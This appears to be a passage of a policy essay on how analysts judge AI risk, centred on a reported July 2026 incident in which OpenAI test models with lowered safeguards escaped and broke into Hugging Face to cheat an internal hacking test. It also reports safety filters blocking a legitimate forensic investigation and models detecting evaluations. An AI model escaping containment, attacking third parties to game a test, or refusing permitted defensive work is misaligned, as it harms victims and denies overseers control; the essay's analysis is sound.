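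Brian Jackson (2026), a RAND researcher, argues for caution in terms that a believer in the AI race could accept. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published in July, he borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that when a system is very complex and its parts are tightly connected, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safety devices the builders install. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that were already complex and tightly connected, so Jackson expects frequent accidents of moderate size. He cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

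He argues that net benefit, after subtracting losses from accidents, is what counts in the long run. A hypothetical example shows how a late adopter could come out ahead. Country A adopts advanced AI two years before Country B. Each gains 100 units a year from it, but A loses 40 units a year to accidents and B loses only 20. After *t* years, A has a net gain of 60 × *t*, and B has 80 × (*t* − 2). B catches up in year 8 and stays ahead from then on. If A loses only 30 units a year to accidents, B catches up in year 16.

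This is a form of net assessment with a separate row for accidents, which SCSP's scorecard lacked. The disagreement between the two papers is about whether an early lead is permanent. The assessment assumes that A doesn't use its two-year start to prevent B from ever catching up. Anyone who shares Hendrycks's view of superintelligence will reject that assumption, because they think the first two years decide the outcome.

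Jackson compares AI accidents to fires. Some start small, like an untended campfire in a dry forest, and others begin with a whole factory in flames. A fire has no intentions and can't be negotiated with, and a careless neighbor can burn down a careful person's house. Jackson therefore wants a country to prepare for damage from other people's AI as well as its own.

### Judging a machine by what it can do

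Suppose a bank gives an AI agent the passwords to its payment system to match invoices. An analyst who followed the capabilities rule would ask what the agent could do with those passwords, however well it had behaved so far. She would probably recommend letting it read the accounts but not move money. This precaution works if the agent has a bug, if a criminal hijacks it, or if it has somehow acquired aims of its own, so she doesn't have to find out which of these is the real danger.

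That is a strength when a system's aims are uncertain. But the rule needs to cover accidents, which Singer's expression leaves out. If the analyst replaces intent with the chance of harmful action from any cause, an agent with a capability of 0.8 and a 5% chance of such action scores 0.04. If she sets that chance at 1, every useful system still looks like a serious threat, and the bank ends up with an agent that has no access to anything and does no work.

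Comparing AI to a hostile state is less helpful. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens an uncontrolled AI to a rogue state, and distinguishes between constraining an actor's intent and limiting its capability. Deterrence constrains intent by threatening something the other side values, such as its cities or its hold on power. Nobody knows what an uncontrolled AI would value, or whether it would value anything in the relevant sense, so there may be nothing to threaten, and limiting its capability would be the only option left.

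In other respects an AI system is easier to study than a state. Developers can inspect its training data, modify the system and switch it off. They can also run it through the same situation a thousand times with small variations, which American officers could not do with the Soviet general staff. An analyst of AI who set intentions aside, as Smith's generation did, would be ignoring some of the best evidence available, even though models have begun to detect when they are being tested.

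An AI system may also not have a single intention. One model can run as thousands of copies with different instructions from different users, and some copies may cause harm while the rest do their jobs. Many copies will work for the analyst's own government, repairing its software and sorting its intelligence reports. Net assessment requires a Red side and a Blue side, but this system is on both, so a general who orders an attack on it may shut down his own defenses.

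*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the Marine Corps University Press, concludes that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI, and proposes a new philosophy of war called "techno-eschatology". That goes too far, because the conventional practice of listing what a system can reach is as useful to the bank as it was to an army intelligence officer. The article also calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, although a weapon is normally under someone's control.

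## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and Washington's response

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that stores AI models and data for other developers. For five days after the company announced the break-in, the public did not know whose agents they were. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had faced a similar puzzle, but a briefer gave them the answer halfway through.

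### Five days without a culprit

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the main dates, one of them from a Reuters report.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it does not know which model the agents used |
| 18–19 | OpenAI employees begin to see signs of an escape in their own systems |
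| 21 | OpenAI says its own models were responsible |
| 27–28 | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline and OpenAI adds a few details |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish, and said it had informed law enforcement. The company thought the agents might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, either of which would have meant misuse by an outsider. In fact, OpenAI had been testing its own models with their safety limits lowered, and they got out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test of hacking skills. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model, and a more powerful model it had not released.

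According to the disclosure, the agents seemed to be running on software made for security research, which suggested that they were part of someone's experiment. But an analyst could also have argued that criminals or state hackers were responsible. The security company Sysdig had reported an autonomous ransomware attack earlier that month, and hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model for spying the year before.

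No known public statement from July 16 to 21 by an official, a security firm or a think tank named China as the attacker. On July 20 Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that the model was unknown and mentioned no country. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company had not publicly blamed anyone, and warned only in general terms that government hackers and criminals were both building such tools. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, came closest to assuming hostile intent. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that his company had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved. The humans who started the chain of events were OpenAI staff, who had set a test and had not chosen the target.

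This silence is only weak evidence that analysts aren't quick to suspect China, because governments seldom blame another state in public within a week, whatever their analysts suspect. Suppose the chance of someone publicly voicing suspicion of China within five days is 20% if analysts are quick to suspect it and 5% if they aren't. Silence is then 80% likely in the first case and 95% in the second, so someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should lower the probability of the first from 50% to about 46%. People outside government also don't know what the agencies told each other, and the FBI declined to comment.

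Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, from which it could reconstruct what they had reached and which passwords they had touched. A capabilities-based analyst wants this kind of information, but it did not show who owned the agents. OpenAI's employees recognized the escape from their own records, and the company then came forward. If the owner had kept quiet, or had been a laboratory in a country that Washington distrusts, the uncertainty could have lasted months instead of five days, and analysts would have had to rely on what they already believed.

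Analysts using Smith's definition of a capability would also have struggled to find the right answer, because the definition left out domestic actors and OpenAI is in San Francisco.

### The Chinese model that helped the victim

China came up during those five days as the home of the model that Hugging Face used to investigate. Its staff had first given the attack log to leading American models, which Hugging Face later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, through their developers' services. The safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They said it did in hours what would usually take days, and that no stolen passwords left the company's network.

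GLM-5.2 was useful here because it was willing to work with attack code, which is also one of its faults. When CAISI tested the model that month, it refused none of ten unexplained requests to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Such willingness helps attackers, and evaluators reasonably count it against a model. It also helps defenders, because a defender who pastes in real attack code looks much like an attacker.

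So Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself and that would not refuse its requests. An equally good American open-weight model would have worked. A developer can also solve the problem of refusals by checking who the customer is, and OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that give vetted defenders fuller access.

David Sacks saw the break-in as a lesson about competition. He had been the White House's AI adviser and, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026), now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. On July 19, when nobody outside OpenAI knew who had attacked Hugging Face, he wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He warned that American companies would lose ground to a rival, and he called for fewer restrictions.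 Three days later, a Reuters report by Soni and Singh reported the same fear, that refusals would drive customers to competitors in Beijing.

Hugging Face had said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Delangue went further than his company and called closed American models dangerous to rely on in an emergency, but his business is built on open ones.

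The episode was most awkward for people who wanted to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Axios had just reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that under a ban on Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that had already failed it. Sherman accepted that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws and that Beijing's own uses of AI threaten the United States, but he objected to sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. Supporters of a ban could reply that it might exempt emergencies, and that GLM-5.2's usefulness in one case does not cancel the help it can give to criminals.

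### How analysts classified the break-in

Once OpenAI had identified its models as the source of the break-in, analysts no longer had to ask which enemy was responsible, but they still had to decide what kind of event it was.

*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House on July 24, treats the break-in as a safety failure caused by misalignment, in which a system pursues the task it was given in ways its makers did not want. The commentary criticizes both Washington and Beijing for arguing over who may have AI instead of what AI does. The escaped model ran on American chips in an American data center for an American company, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped it. The government's new procedure for approving models before release would not have stopped it either, because the procedure was voluntary and came too late, after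 the private testing during which the model escaped.

Two former security officials who now work for AI companies used similar language. Sasha Baker was the Pentagon's acting under-secretary for policy before she joined OpenAI, and Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council before he joined Anthropic. On a podcast reported in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Baker called the break-in "reward hacking", which means earning a good score by a method that the test's designers did not intend. She said such a failure doesn't require "a nefarious intent". Singer's formula leaves out such failures, but Baker wanted a new approach to safety because of them. Chhabra said the break-in clearly showed the problem of alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

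Neither of them looked for foreign involvement, but OpenAI had already admitted responsibility, so their answers don't show how they would have reasoned on July 17. Baker also had an employer to protect. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reported that many observers thought OpenAI was trying to shift the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI by speaking of an "unprecedented cyber incident". Baker is open to the same criticism for calling the incident an example of "model determination", though she added that the company was reexamining how it contained its models.

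Both guests also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, which was the first subject of the podcast. Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months and thought it might be 18 months if Chinese companies stopped training their models on the answers of American ones. People with security backgrounds could evidently pay attention to both the accident and the rival, but the guests discussed them separately and did not consider whether the race had made the accident more likely.

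Tom Uren, formerly an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, saw the break-in as a preview of a cyber threat. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) argues that somebody would soon be able to do on purpose what OpenAI's models had done by accident. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

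His reasoning implies that open-weight models comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, would arrive roughly between November 2026 and February 2027, and that models comparable to OpenAI's unreleased one would come later. The forecast is sensible. But because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, an American company's accident was being treated as evidence of the danger of Chinese models within three days of the company admitting it. Uren thought an outright ban made no sense. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* did not discuss China, and compared the two companies' accounts to draw lessons for network defenders.

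Others used such incidents to argue for talks. Xiao (2026) wrote on September 3, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that it was remarkable that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024 while incidents with advanced systems multiplied. Xiao is deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the argument for talks also came from the Chinese security field.

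Chinese coverage was split much as American coverage was. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) compares two examples. *Science and Technology Daily* asked how defenders could spot and limit dangerous behavior when agents work together, while the other report emphasized the Chinese model that had helped with the investigation.

### Talks with Beijing and a refusal to slow down

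Senior American officials made their strongest statements that week about the danger from a Chinese rival rather than about the break-in. Uren reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying American models, and that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions would be "on the table". They were reacting to Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model, and would have made the same complaint if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test.

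Two months later Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported on September 26 that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems far beyond human ability.) The stated danger was the technology, and the channel could cover accidents in either country.

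The channel will be useful only if governments learn of an incident in time. OpenAI's agents began their attack on July 9, and the company's employees first noticed signs of it nine days later. Until then, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have known about the attack before Washington knew that Americans were responsible. The announcement, as The Korea Times quotes it, does not define an incident or require either side to report one.

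On the day the two governments published the results, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." This time he treated a rival, China, as the danger. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was not looking to open American AI to China.

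His estimate was well above CAISI's and at least twice Baker's guess of about six months. Some supporters of the chip controls value a lead because it leaves time for testing, but Trump treated it as something to extend.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which gives the force the task of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World". The other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, whose laboratory tests AI models.

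Clayton explained the risk in terms of rivals. "Not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The unidentified risks might include accidents, but he treated being first as the solution to all of them.

His instructions are broader than that remark. The force is to review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend how the government could respond better. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Journal's account of the force's charter, reports that the recommendations must rely on powers the government already has. This part of the job concerns the technology and would apply to an event like July's,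 which the public learned about from two companies' blog posts.

The choice of an intelligence chief does not prove that the habits of threat assessment now govern AI policy, because Clayton has little professional training in them. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career spent mostly in corporate law and financial regulation, with some work on cybersecurity, and he had been director of national intelligence for only two months. His agencies' training may still affect what they send him. They are usually strongest at collecting secrets abroad, but the failures he has to review could happen in California.

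### Joint guardrails

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day he told reporters that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had said on September 29 that he did not want to govern AI together with Xi. He gave no details. At the same press conference, he said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of AI, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That remark is the clearest statement in the whole sequence of events that the technology itself could be dangerous.

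The most specific commitment was that people should be involved in military decisions made with AI. This commitment does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The official Chinese news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi proposed working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, a subject that Chen Yixin's article had barely touched two months earlier. As of November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

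A military rule would not have applied to the July break-in, since no army was involved, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who studies China, thought the danger it addresses was serious. He told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that analysts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wanted them to do this "homework" first. He also worried that China's armed forces would use AI to act faster than their opponents, so he saw competition with China and AI error as parts of the same problem.

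Bessent described the military agreement on television on November 20. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

Bessent's claim that AI attacks come from China is false as a generalization. The attacking models in July were American, and a Chinese model helped the victim. The Chinese state hackers of 2025 had also used an American model. Bessent may have been thinking of criminals who download Chinese models, and there were real cases of that by the autumn, including the reported attacks on South Korean banks. But as treasury secretary he had led preparations for the May summit with Xi, where AI was on the agenda, and he made the claim four months after OpenAI's admission. He is a former investor, so professional training in threat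 assessment cannot explain the claim. It looks more like the language of an administration that sees AI as a race.

### What followed the break-in and what it caused

Most of these steps came after the break-in, but several had begun before it.

| Step | Danger named | Before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, July | Rival | Commerce had considered restricting several of them in 2025 |
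| AI dialogue, September | Technology | Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold it |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Technology | Experts were proposing a crisis hotline in May |
| Refusal to slow down, September | Rival | Already the president's position |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Rival in Clayton's remarks, technology in part of the charter | No known plan |
| Joint guardrails, November | Both | The two countries agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons |

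The first row relies on SiliconANGLE (2026), and the dialogue has the clearest history. Before the May summit, American officials had said they wanted to discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan reported. Nonstate actors are people such as terrorists and criminals, so Washington's original subject was misuse. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was already calling for the two countries to work together on AI governance on May 19. The wider word "incidents", used in September, could also cover a different problem, an American company losing control of its own agents. The break-in may have caused that change, but neither government has publicly said so, and analysts quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails* were already worried about an "out of control" scenario in May.

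Washington had also begun to treat American models as dangerous before July. In June the administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that someone had got around the safeguards on one of them. Those controls were designed to keep technology from foreigners, but the administration used them to respond to a weakness in an American product. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

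The Super Intelligence Force is the measure most likely to have resulted from the break-in. AFP reported that worries in Washington had grown because of a series of escapes by OpenAI's systems, starting with the one in July, and reviewing how the government learns of breaches is an obvious response to them. Voters' fears about jobs and researchers' public warnings added to the pressure to act. The November guardrails had even more possible causes. WGCU mentions technology outages that had led Trump to replace his cyber director, and midterm voters in both parties who opposed unlimited building of data centers. With so many pressures at once, nobody can say what Trump would have agreed to in Shenzhen if OpenAI's agents had not escaped.

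### New evidence for old arguments

Analysts mostly fitted the break-in into arguments they were already making. Delangue had opposed restrictions on open models before his company needed an open model. Baker, who had been talking to governments about AI for about two years, under two administrations, said the subject had become more prominent but "the gist of the conversations hasn't changed all that much". None of the people discussed above said publicly that the break-in had made them give up a view about China.

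Security specialists had moved some way from older habits by July 2026, though the change had probably started earlier. A Brookings essay recalls a belief, from before ChatGPT, that rivals were putting AI systems on or near the nuclear button, although everyone knew how unreliable those systems were. It describes this as projecting the worst of a new technology onto the worst instincts of an adversary. In July 2026 specialists discussed an AI system's failure without attributing it to anyone's instincts, but they had been told whose system it was.

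Analysts can also reach new conclusions without changing how they reason. Before July, someone listing suspects for an unexplained attack could leave out an American company's own test, because no well-known attack had come from one. Leaving it out now would be a mistake by the ordinary standards of intelligence work. The response to the next unattributed attack by AI agents will show whether analysts have added this possibility to the list, and whether anyone asks the American laboratories about it before asking whether Beijing was responsible. The Super Intelligence Force's first report could give an earlier indication. It will cover AI's risks and opportunities and is due within 120 days of the force's creation, by about February 1, 2027.
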